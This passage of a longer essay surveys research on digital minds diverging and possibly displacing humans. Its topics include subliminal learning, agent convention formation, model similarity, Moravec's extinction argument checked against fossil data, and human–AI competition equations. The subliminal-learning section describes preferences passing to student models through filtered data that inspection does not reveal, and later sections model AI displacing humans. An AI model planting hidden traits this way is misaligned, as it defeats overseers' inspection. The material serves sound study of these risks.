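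But a student learns from a finite sample, so it can miss rare skills. Adding teachers does not necessarily help. If a student learns from the average of N teachers, a rare skill is about N times more likely to be in the mixture, but when it is there, it appears N times less often. Gilestro shows that the skill is no more likely to reach the student than if the student had learned from one teacher picked at random. Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin in 1867, arguing that if offspring are an average of their parents, each cross halves a rare advantage, which is soon lost. A developer can avoid this dilution by finding out which teacher is best at each skill and using only that teacher's examples of it.

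### Traits that pass unseen between relatives

Distillation can also transmit traits that do not appear in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, they tell a teacher model to love a certain animal and then have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to the animal and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then tends to name that animal as its favourite.

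Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) got the same result when they repeated the experiment with the Qwen and Gemma models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They also tested preferences for politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher primed to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. A simple classifier trained to distinguish an animal-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

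The effect varied widely. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues do not know why Ministral was an exception, but it suggests that developers might be able to prevent the effect. Ordinary text can also transmit preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students acquired preferences from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, although the effect was strong for only two of five traits.

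Transmission is much weaker between models with different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences, which a Qwen teacher wrote after being instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, though runs on a smaller sample showed the same gap. The paper also cites work in which hidden influence passed between model families through natural language, which seems to carry it to unrelated models more readily than numbers do.

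*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference. A preference corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and pushing a model in that direction makes it better at predicting the numbers that a teacher with the preference would write. Training a student on those numbers therefore moves it towards the preference. In the paper's experiments, pushing improved the predictions most reliably when the direction and the numbers came from the same model. Part of the direction is specific to one model, so it helps a student with different internals less.

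Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common method of training adapters. The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tuned its models in the original experiments, so neither study can settle whether the effect depends on LoRA. There is also little evidence on unrelated models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), for example, used only teachers and students with the same base.

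If the effect is general, common descent would matter for this kind of exchange even where it does not matter for merging. A settlement that reads everything it receives from home but runs none of it would also be less protected. If it trained its own models on those messages while both places still used the same base model, its models could acquire home's preferences, and inspecting the messages might not reveal this. Changing to a new base model would block much of the transfer through numbers and code, but perhaps not through ordinary language.

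## Groups of AI agents that form their own conventions

Conflicting conventions make models harder to merge, and Gilestro expects conflicts to accumulate whenever lineages choose their conventions independently. But separate groups might keep making the same choices. Researchers can test this by letting copies of a language model agree on a convention, then repeating the experiment with a new group that has no record of the previous group.

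### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tests whether groups of AI agents form conventions, using the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. The experimenters pair agents at random, and each agent picks a name from a list without seeing its partner's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. All the agents in a group are copies of one language model, and each agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its last five rounds. The prompt doesn't mention a group, so agents have a reason to match their partner but none to seek wider agreement.

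In the main experiment, groups of 24 agents chose from ten letters. Several letters were about equally popular at first, then one spread quickly until every agent used it. This happened with all four models (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama). Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The researchers ran a simpler version, in which agents could choose only the letters Q and M, with 40 separate groups of each model. If a share p of the groups settle on M, two groups picked at random will have different conventions with probability 2p(1 − p).

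| Model | Groups that settled on M | Groups that settled on Q | Chance that two groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 | about 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 | about 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 46% |

If groups chose purely by chance, any two groups would make different choices half the time. Groups of Claude agents came close to that rate, while groups of the two newer Llama models always made the same choice. The outcome also depended on the options. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob", but when they chose between F and J, 24 settled on F and 16 on J.

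Individual agents did not have these preferences at the start. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance even in 10,000 trials. The bias came from how they reacted to their first few rounds. Agents almost always repeated a name after matching their partner and almost always switched after failing to match. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and every match on M made the next one more likely. Testing a single agent would therefore not reveal which convention a society of its copies will adopt.

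In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models could be reproducing text about the naming game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the strength and direction of the bias vary from model to model, which is hard to explain by memorized text alone. Ashery and colleagues had also found biased agreement when they reworded the prompt and used random strings as names. The dispute matters less for the conjecture than for claims about spontaneous culture, because separate groups would still end up with the same convention if they agreed only because their model had memorized the same text.

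### Larger groups leave less to chance

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models respond to every possible memory in a two-word game, which let them simulate groups far larger than would be practical with live models. They tested eleven pairs of words and found that larger groups were more likely to choose the same word every time. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", for example, the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as group size increased.

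Above a threshold size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold was two agents for one combination of model and words, and around 10,000 for another. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome, much as drift can fix a rare variant in a small population. In a large group, lucky matches for the two words roughly cancel out, so even a slight bias in how agents react to their memories decides the outcome.

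This counts against the first part of the conjecture. Two settlements that each ran a million copies of the same mind could well adopt the same new convention without communicating or trying to coordinate.

Groups built on different models did diverge, however. Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly identical tendencies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a similar contrast in an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game of donating to one another for ten generations. The better-scoring half of each generation survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those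 built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment could not separate the effect of selection from each model's own tendencies when writing new strategies, but the outcome depends on the model under either explanation.

Separated settlements might therefore keep the same conventions until they redesign their minds. After that, each could develop its own conventions as reliably as they had both developed the same ones before.

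A choice between two words is also much simpler than a culture. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave groups of three agents a way to send messages and a shared text store that gradually decayed, so any text the agents didn't maintain was lost. In run after run, the agents divided up roles, set rules for coordinating and invented worlds and myths, but the texts often differed greatly between runs. Two such groups would have similar institutions but different stories, and perhaps different file formats. Chance may have more influence here than in a two-word game, because there are many choices and each depends on earlier ones.

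### How many newcomers it takes to change a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how well an established convention resists change. They introduced committed agents, which always used the other name whatever their partners did. With Claude, five committed agents in a group of 24 (21%) were enough to convert the rest, whichever name the group had started with. In Llama 3 groups of 48, switching from M to Q took six committed agents (12.5%), but switching from Q to M took only one. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, but needed ten of 24 to abandon M. Llama 2 groups resisted change the most, needing 16 of 24 agents committed to Q before the others abandoned M.

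*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated this kind of test with twelve models. Experiments with people put the critical share at 21 to 25%. The study could estimate a share for seven models, and none fell in the human range. Two changed their convention at 20%, and five needed at least 30%. Two other models kept their convention at every share tested, and two more never formed one.

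A trickle of migrants will probably not reunite two settlements that have already adopted different conventions, although a single migrant per generation can be enough to limit genetic divergence between populations. An agent loses points whenever it uses a name that few others use, so ordinary newcomers have good reason to adopt the local one. Newcomers who refuse to adapt convert the others only once they make up a large enough share of the population. In theoretical models, that share is between 10 and 40%, or 100,000 to 400,000 agents in a settlement of a million.

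The exception is a convention the local minds hold only weakly, as groups of Llama 3 agents held Q. A real society could also discuss a change and agree on a date to make it, which the agents in these experiments could not do.

### Similar answers from different makers

Most of today's language models come from competing companies, yet their answers can be strikingly similar. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and put 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical answers. Answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average.

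The 50 most similar answers to a request typically came from about eight different models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Even these had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported for different models.

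An effect remained after this correction. Between 20 and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of the pairs in the original study. But the 61% comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of how much a single model repeats itself, so it is not direct evidence that different models give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated that the top 50 answers would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model had written them. They came from only eight.

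The clearest sign of convergence, found in both studies, is that models tend to compare time to a river. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original study's models. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Nobody knows how often people would give this answer today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model.

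These are also only default answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to avoid whatever metaphor most language models would choose, or to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. Settlements that wanted different things from their digital minds could easily move them away from these defaults.

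### Whether models come to see the world alike

Minds that answered differently might still have similar internals, which could make it easier for them to exchange parts. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. In their 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, whatever their design and training data. If that is right, separated minds that studied the same universe would stay alike in their internal representations as well as in their knowledge.

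Recent tests give different answers about how far this goes. Researchers can compare the whole arrangement of two models' representations, including how far apart everything is, or only check whether each item has the same nearest neighbours. Two models might both place "cat" next to "lion" but put the pair at different distances from "truck". *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for the higher similarity scores that larger models, and a choice among many layers, produce by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction the trend towards greater similarity in larger models mostly disappeared for the whole arrangement but remained for nearest neighbours.

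Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend because of how it handles the choice of layer. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

Models may be alike for reasons other than the world they describe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from their common architecture. The trained models agreed mainly in how they took in a problem and much less in how they reasoned towards an answer. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models group related concepts together. Three grouped concepts that tend to come up in the same context, but only one grouped true synonyms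 in unfamiliar wording. That result is more consistent with models having learned which words occur together in similar training texts than with a shared understanding of reality.

Settlements that designed new architectures and trained on their own records would lose both these sources of similarity. They might still partly agree about which things are alike, since the nearest-neighbour result has held up best so far.

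### Forums where agents gather

The largest agent communities that researchers have studied are on Moltbook, a Reddit-like website where only AI agents post. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) examined 100 days of its activity, from January to May 2026, during which about 179,000 agents wrote 3.1 million posts in 8,683 forums. They selected 42 steadily active forums, leaving out the general one that nearly every agent used. For each week, they measured how similar the posts within a forum were and how much word frequencies differed between forums.

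The forums' vocabularies grew apart over 17 weeks. The average difference between two forums rose by a third, from 0.39 to 0.52 on an index that is 0 when word frequencies are identical, and the difference increased in 816 of the 861 pairs of forums. Posts within the same forum became significantly more alike in 12 of the 42 forums and significantly less alike in eight, most of which were large or had many newcomers.

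Agents that stayed for a long time hardly changed how they wrote. The differences between forums grew because newcomers joined forums where their writing already fitted in, and because agents that wrote like the rest of their forum stayed active longer. Posts close to a forum's typical language also received more votes. Migrants in Wright's island model are a random sample, but agents on Moltbook moved to forums that matched their writing, so movement between groups could increase the differences. If digital minds could choose where to settle, free travel might do the same.

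But groups of agents may develop different vocabularies simply because they discuss different subjects. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), 73% of the content in the philosophy forum concerned consciousness and agents' identity, while other forums dealt with trading. A forum that stays closer to its subject will develop a more distinctive vocabulary even if its members have no customs of their own.

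*MoltNet* (2026) comes closer to measuring customs. It looked for recurring patterns in how agents wrote their posts and found what it counts as norms in 130 of 189 forums. Agents also complained when others flooded a forum with posts that broke its pattern. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the average content across the whole site settled quickly while individual posts stayed varied, so the agents did not all drift towards one way of talking.

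Moltbook is a weak test of isolation because any agent could post in any forum. The agents also had fixed instructions and apparently no long-term memory, so they could hardly have learned a local culture even if one had existed. Minds that keep memories and continue to be trained might adapt to their neighbours, as people on human forums do.

### National families of models

Shared data, base models and users make groups of AI systems more alike. Developers train on much of the same human writing, and increasingly on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one reason rival models sound alike. Models fine-tuned from the same base model inherit its habits, and companies that compete for the same customers reward the same kinds of answer. Groups grow apart because many choices are arbitrary, and once enough agents in a group have made one, everyone who deals with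 them has a reason to make it too.

In their March 2026 preprint *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski predict that different laws, languages and data requirements will split AI into national families, much as geographical isolation splits a species. They score a model from 0 to 1 on each of capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local rules. The model's fitness in a given place is the weighted average of these scores, with weights that vary by place. They suggest that a regulated European bank might give trust a weight of 0.35 and compliance 0.30, while a Silicon Valley start-up might give capability 0.45 and affordability 0.30.

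Their central claim is that the best designs for two places must differ by at least a constant κ times the difference between the weights. They call this split a mathematical necessity, but it is necessary only if κ is above zero, which depends on which models are available. The following example uses invented model scores and divides the rest of each customer's weight equally between the two remaining criteria.

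| Model | Capability | Trust | Affordability | Compliance | Fitness for the bank | Fitness for the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large foreign model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Small local model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Large model, audited and hosted locally | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

If only the first two models are available, the bank and the start-up choose differently, as Baciak and colleagues predict. If the large model's maker has it audited and runs it on European servers, both customers choose it, although the models' weights haven't changed. Whether national families split therefore depends on how cheaply one model can satisfy several sets of rules, and nobody can work that out from the weights alone.

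Baciak and colleagues say that procurement records and regulatory filings could supply real weights for their model, but they leave full calibration to future work. They cite the acceleration in AI capabilities as support, but faster progress doesn't show that models in different countries are growing apart. The similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* give a rough check. DeepSeek's V3 scored 0.82 with another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and 0.81 with the American GPT-4o. National origin made almost no difference in that comparison, although the requests were in English and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

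The prediction also concerns which model is best suited to a place, not whether models from two places can still exchange working parts. The Avida experiments give some reason to expect that adapting to different places could make such exchange harder, since populations in different environments stayed partly isolated even when they exchanged many migrants. But unlike those populations, AI models can start again from a common ancestor. A country that wants its own model can fine-tune one of the few open base models that much of the world already builds on, and replace it when a better one comes out. Its models would then comply with local laws and work in the local language while sharing most of their weights with models elsewhere.

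## Moravec's comparison with the mammals of South America

The experiments on digital organisms, merged models and groups of agents mostly concern the first part of the conjecture, that digital minds would split into separate lineages. The best-known argument for the second part, that they would displace living things, draws on fossil evidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in his book *Robot* (1999), and it reached many more readers when Joy (2000) quoted it in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*.

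### An argument about prices

Moravec wrote that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." His example was South America, which the sea separated from North America ten million years ago. In his account, the continent was full of marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. Then the Isthmus of Panama rose, and placental mammals, whose young develop for longer in the womb, came from the north. They had slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials.

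Moravec expected superior robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market, without attacking anyone. Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond human reach. People who could no longer afford what they needed to live would die out. He thought humans had some time, because governments interfere with markets. Taxes on robot industries could support people very comfortably, perhaps for a long time. But according to Joy, he still expected robots to succeed us eventually.

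In this argument, humans suffer because the machines compete with each other. This connects the two parts of the conjecture, because many separate lineages would probably bid against each other harder than one group that coordinated its purchases.

Moravec's general rule is hard to test. If "superior" just means "the one that survived", the rule is true by definition. Testing it would require measuring superiority in another way, such as efficiency, and then checking whether the more efficient species won. The principle of competitive exclusion is narrower than Moravec's rule, because it covers only species with identical niches. *The Limits to AIs* recounts how the biologist Georgii Gause demonstrated the principle in 1934 by putting two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in one flask with one food supply, where one species died out. That experiment was much simpler than competition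 between the mammals of two continents.

### What lived in South America

South America was mostly isolated for more than 50 million years, but marsupials were only part of its fauna. Its large plant-eaters included native hoofed placental mammals such as *Macrauchenia*, which looked something like a camel, and *Toxodon*, which was built more like a rhinoceros. The sloths, anteaters and armadillos were also placental. Monkeys and the ancestors of capybaras had arrived from Africa tens of millions of years earlier, probably on floating vegetation. Since the animals that lived like deer were placental, their disappearance can't show that placental mammals are superior to marsupials.

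Moravec's pouched tigers had a real counterpart in the sparassodonts, a group of predators closely related to marsupials. Their weights ranged from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms, according to *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022). Some looked like foxes, and others had sabre teeth. The sparassodonts all died out, but some marsupials survived. Opossums still live in South America, and one species has spread as far as Canada.

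The exchange of animals also took far longer than a few thousand years. Ground sloths reached North America about 9 million years ago, and a relative of the raccoon reached South America about 7.3 million years ago, according to *In the Wake of Invasion*. Both must have crossed water, because the isthmus was not complete until roughly 3 million years ago. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* describes the exchange as coming in pulses, as sea levels and the climate changed.

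Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, collected 325 records of animals and plants crossing between North and South America. The earliest crossings date from about 23 million years ago. Crossings became continuous from about 15 million years ago and much more frequent in the last 5.5 million years, as the climate cooled. Most groups showed no clear preference for one direction. However, 245 of the records are of mammals, so there is little evidence about most other groups.

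### Equal traffic across the isthmus

Northern mammals did fare better in the south than southern mammals did in the north. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, tested four possible reasons: northern mammals might have moved more readily, northern mammals might have produced more new groups after they arrived, southern mammals might have gone extinct more often at home, or the north might have had more kinds of mammal that could migrate. They used 19,878 fossil finds, counted genera (groups of closely related species), and corrected for the far larger number of fossils found in North America.

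They found no significant difference in how readily mammals moved south or north. During the main period of exchange, between 2.6 million and 126,000 years ago, the rate was 0.65 crossings per genus per million years southwards and 0.60 northwards. Immigrants in the south did not diversify significantly faster than immigrants in the north either.

The difference came from higher extinction among the southern natives. During the Pliocene, 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, they died out at a rate of 0.32 per genus per million years, compared with 0.18 for northern natives. From the preceding period to the Pliocene, the number of native genera fell by 52% in the south and 25% in the north. By the time the exchange peaked, the south had half as many native genera as the north, so fewer could migrate north.

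The study's counts for that peak show how well some southern groups did.

| Group | Native genera on home continent | Immigrant genera on the other continent | Immigrants relative to natives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and camels | 34 | 21 | 62% |
| Northern carnivores | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| Northern rodents | 71 | 12 | 17% |
| Southern sloths and anteaters | 16 | 9 | 56% |
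| Southern armadillos and their relatives | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Southern rodents | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Southern notoungulates, such as *Toxodon* | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Southern litopterns, such as *Macrauchenia* | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Sloths and anteaters did better by this measure than northern carnivores, and southern rodents did slightly better than northern ones. Across all the orders for which the study gives counts, the north had 194 native genera and 62 immigrant genera in the south, a ratio of 32%. The south had 65 native genera and 19 immigrant genera in the north, a ratio of 29%. The two continents were therefore about equally successful relative to their numbers of native genera.

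The outcome also depended on where the animals settled. About 45% of South America's living mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, according to Carrillo and colleagues. In North America, 37% descend from southern immigrants if Central America is included, but only 10% if it is not. In Panama, mammals of southern origin rose from 5% of the fauna about 20 million years ago to 57% today. Southern mammals spread through the tropics but mostly failed to establish themselves further north. Their rise in Panama is hard to explain if northern mammals were superior in general.

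### What killed the southern mammals

The newcomers might still have caused the high extinction rate, but the timing makes this less likely. In the Pliocene, when South America's native mammals were dying out fastest, mammals were crossing at only about a twentieth of the later rate. Most of the northern immigrants arrived after the worst losses.

Carrillo and colleagues discuss several other causes. The climate of southern South America became cooler and drier at the end of the Pliocene. About 3.3 million years ago, 37% of genera and 53% of species disappeared from the Pampas, the plains of Argentina. Their last fossils lie close to a layer with evidence of a meteorite impact. Most of the Pliocene fossils come from this region, so nobody knows whether the extinction affected the whole continent.

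The few early immigrants may have contributed in ways other than competition. Native hoofed mammals had not evolved alongside placental carnivores and may have been easy prey for them, while northern deer and camels had long lived with such predators. Carrillo and colleagues find this more plausible than the older idea that northern plant-eaters outcompeted southern ones. In an interview with Azar (2020), *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*, Carrillo added parasites and diseases as possible causes and suggested that several causes had worked together. He called the traditional story that southern mammals were less competitive an oversimplification.

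The sparassodonts come closest to Moravec's description, since placental carnivores later occupied their niches. But Tarquini and colleagues found that about 17 million years ago, roughly ten million years before the first northern carnivores arrived, sparassodont species began to die out faster than new ones appeared. The rates at which species appeared and disappeared were related to the variety of available prey, the climate, sea level and the rise of the Andes, though many of these correlations only just passed the study's threshold. Neither rate was significantly related to the number of other predators.

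*No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) examines the most famous pair of rivals, the southern sabre-tooth *Thylacosmilus* and the northern sabre-toothed cats of the genus *Smilodon*, by comparing the climates in which their fossils occur. One *Smilodon* species lived in mostly different climates from *Thylacosmilus*. The other could have lived in similar climates, but it probably never met *Thylacosmilus*, which is known only from Argentina, where that *Smilodon* species has not been found. This evidence is weak because the main comparison used only 28 fossil records and because animals that share a climate may not share prey. Still, the pair no longer looks like the clearest example of a northern species displacing its southern equivalent.

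The final losses were much faster. *Toxodon*, *Macrauchenia* and the giant ground sloth *Megatherium* had lived alongside northern mammals for a very long time before they died out about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* describes an unresolved debate over whether human hunters, climate change or both caused the extinction. It took about as long as Moravec said, and if humans caused it, a newcomer with a better brain eliminated species that had survived every earlier arrival. But those humans would have done so by hunting, whereas Moravec's robots would remove humans by outbidding them.

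The fossils therefore don't support a law that superior competitors nearly always eliminate inferior ones. They also don't show that humans would be safe from robots, because Moravec expected robots to be further ahead of us than any northern mammal was of its southern neighbours.

### When competition allows both to survive

Ecologists have a standard model that shows when one competitor eliminates another. Like the predator and prey equations that Forgan used for probes, it is named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For a human population H and an AI population A, it reads

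dH/dt = r<sub>H</sub>H(1 − (H + αA)/K<sub>H</sub>)

dA/dt = r<sub>A</sub>A(1 − (A + βH)/K<sub>A</sub>)

The rates r<sub>H</sub> and r<sub>A</sub> determine how fast each population grows when it is small. The capacities K<sub>H</sub> and K<sub>A</sub> are the sizes each population would reach without the other. α measures the effect of AI on humans. If α is 0.3, each AI uses as much of what humans need as 0.3 of a person would. β measures the effect of humans on AI in the same way.

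Suppose that human capacity is 100, AI capacity is 200, α is 0.3 and β is 0.5. To see whether humans can survive, imagine that hardly any are left and the AI population is at its full capacity of 200. The AIs then take up the equivalent of 0.3 × 200 = 60 human places out of 100. That leaves 40 free, so the human population grows. The same test for AI gives 0.5 × 100 = 50 places taken out of 200, so a small AI population also grows. Neither can eliminate the other. In general, both survive if

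αK<sub>A</sub> < K<sub>H</sub> and βK<sub>H</sub> < K<sub>A</sub>.

The populations stop changing when H + αA = K<sub>H</sub> and A + βH = K<sub>A</sub>. Solving these together gives

H = (K<sub>H</sub> − αK<sub>A</sub>)/(1 − αβ) and A = (K<sub>A</sub> − βK<sub>H</sub>)/(1 − αβ).

In the example, H is 40/0.85, or about 47, and A is 150/0.85, or about 176. The table shows what happens when AI has a different effect on humans or a different capacity, with human capacity kept at 100 and β at 0.5.

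| Effect of AI on humans (α) | AI capacity | Final human population | Final AI population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 84 | 158 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 47 | 176 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 12 | 294 |
| 0.3 | 340 | 0 | 340 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Humans disappear if α rises to 0.6, because 200 AIs then take up 120 human places and only 100 exist. They also disappear if α stays at 0.3 and AI capacity rises above about 333, so an increase in the number of AIs is enough even if each one is no more harmful than before. Even in the original example, where humans and AIs coexist, more than half of the human population is gone.

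The conditions for survival do not include the growth rates. If digital minds copied themselves a thousand times faster, that would change how soon the populations reached their final sizes, but not the sizes themselves. Growth rates matter more when each population badly harms the other. If α is 0.6 and β is 2.5, both conditions fail, and the winner depends on each population's starting size and growth rate. Humans would then have an advantage because they were here first.

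### What the equations leave out

The coefficients in this model never change, and it doesn't include decisions. But a human population that saw itself shrinking could stop building machines, and digital minds could decide to take less than they were able to.

The model also leaves out property and law. A tree can take light from the grass below it, but a company that wants a farmer's field normally has to buy or lease it. A law could also reserve land and energy for humans. If the reserve could support 30 people, the human population in the model would not fall below 30, however many AIs there were.

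Trade can reverse the result. Suppose AIs design better crops and medicines, which raises human capacity from 100 to 150, and nothing else in the original example changes. The human population then settles at about 106, more than it would have been without AI. The equations also leave out the possibility that each population needs the other to reproduce.

The word "population" is awkward for digital minds, because a thousand paused copies use almost no electricity, while one mind running at high speed may use as much as a town. Measuring A in computing power or energy would make more sense than counting minds.

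### Data centres and the price of electricity

AI already competes with people for electricity. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3%. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films.

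The effect is much greater where data centres are concentrated. PJM runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, including northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. It pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, at prices set by auction. For most of the region, the price per megawatt per day rose from $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year and $329.17 for the year that began in June 2026. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. Power plant closures and stricter rules for rating plants' reliability also pushed the price up.

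Households pay part of this through their bills, whether or not they use AI. This is Moravec's mechanism on a small scale, and the price cap that PJM had agreed with the governor of Pennsylvania is a small-scale response to it. Without the cap, the price for 2026–27 would have been about $389.

Land is a less serious constraint so far. *The Limits to AIs* puts the average solar energy at Earth's best sites at about 200 watts per square metre. Suppose ordinary farmland gets half as much, panels convert a fifth of it into electricity, and they cover half the ground. Each square metre of land then yields about 10 watts, so solar farms could have supplied all the world's data centres in 2024 from about 4,700 square kilometres, an area equal to 0.03% of the world's cropland. Competition for land is therefore mostly local, for sites with good grid connections. Governments can ease it, as the US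 Department of Energy did in 2025 when it identified 16 federal sites that might be suitable for AI data centres.

The competitors in all of these cases are human firms. An AI model does not own a power station or keep what it earns. Companies buy its electricity because they expect people to pay for the results, and they switch the model off if nobody does. Whether AI systems might one day reproduce without human control is a separate dispute.

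But human control does not necessarily protect other species. Ranchers decide how many cattle to keep, and cattle have still displaced wild animals from grassland. If people build enough data centres, these could displace other species in the same way, even if no AI system acts for itself.

### Whether machines would want to live elsewhere

One reply to Moravec comes from *Pan-Evo* (2024), which argues that AI might do little harm to biology if both sides behaved intelligently, because the best environments for humans and machines are vastly different. The two might then separate, in something like the formation of new species.

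*The Limits to AIs* develops this idea and expects a "treeline" between humans and AI. Trees usually outcompete grass for light, but above a certain altitude trees can't grow, so grass no longer has to compete with them. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and badly in wet tropical forests, where clouds cut their output by 40 to 60%, and at high latitudes. About 30 to 40% of ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. The essay argues that because the minerals for panels and computers are limited, AIs would put the panels and computers where there was most sunlight.

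Space would be better still, because a panel in orbit can receive 1,360 watts per square metre all the time, nearly seven times the figure for the best sites on Earth. Machines there would have to get rid of waste heat and withstand radiation, but both problems are solvable, according to the essay. The machines would also need minerals, many of which they could get from the Moon, Mars and asteroids.

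The comparison with a treeline is imperfect because trees cannot live above one, but a solar panel in a cloudy place still produces about half as much electricity as one in a desert. Digital minds would have no reason to use cloudy places while better sites were available, but they might once the deserts were full. Today's data centres do not follow the pattern either, since many are near cities, where they have fast connections to their users, even though some deserts get more sunlight.

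In the competition equations, living in different places reduces α, the effect of each AI on humans, but the outcome for humans depends on α multiplied by AI capacity. If α fell from 0.3 to 0.01, humans could coexist with up to 10,000 AIs instead of 333, but would still disappear if there were more. Moving AIs to space therefore helps only if their total take from Earth stays close to zero as their numbers grow. A very large orbital civilization could do a lot of damage even if each AI took only a little of Earth's copper. Even in the hopeful future that *The Limits to AIs* describes, AIs have mined whatever humans left, and a smaller human population lives with less technology.

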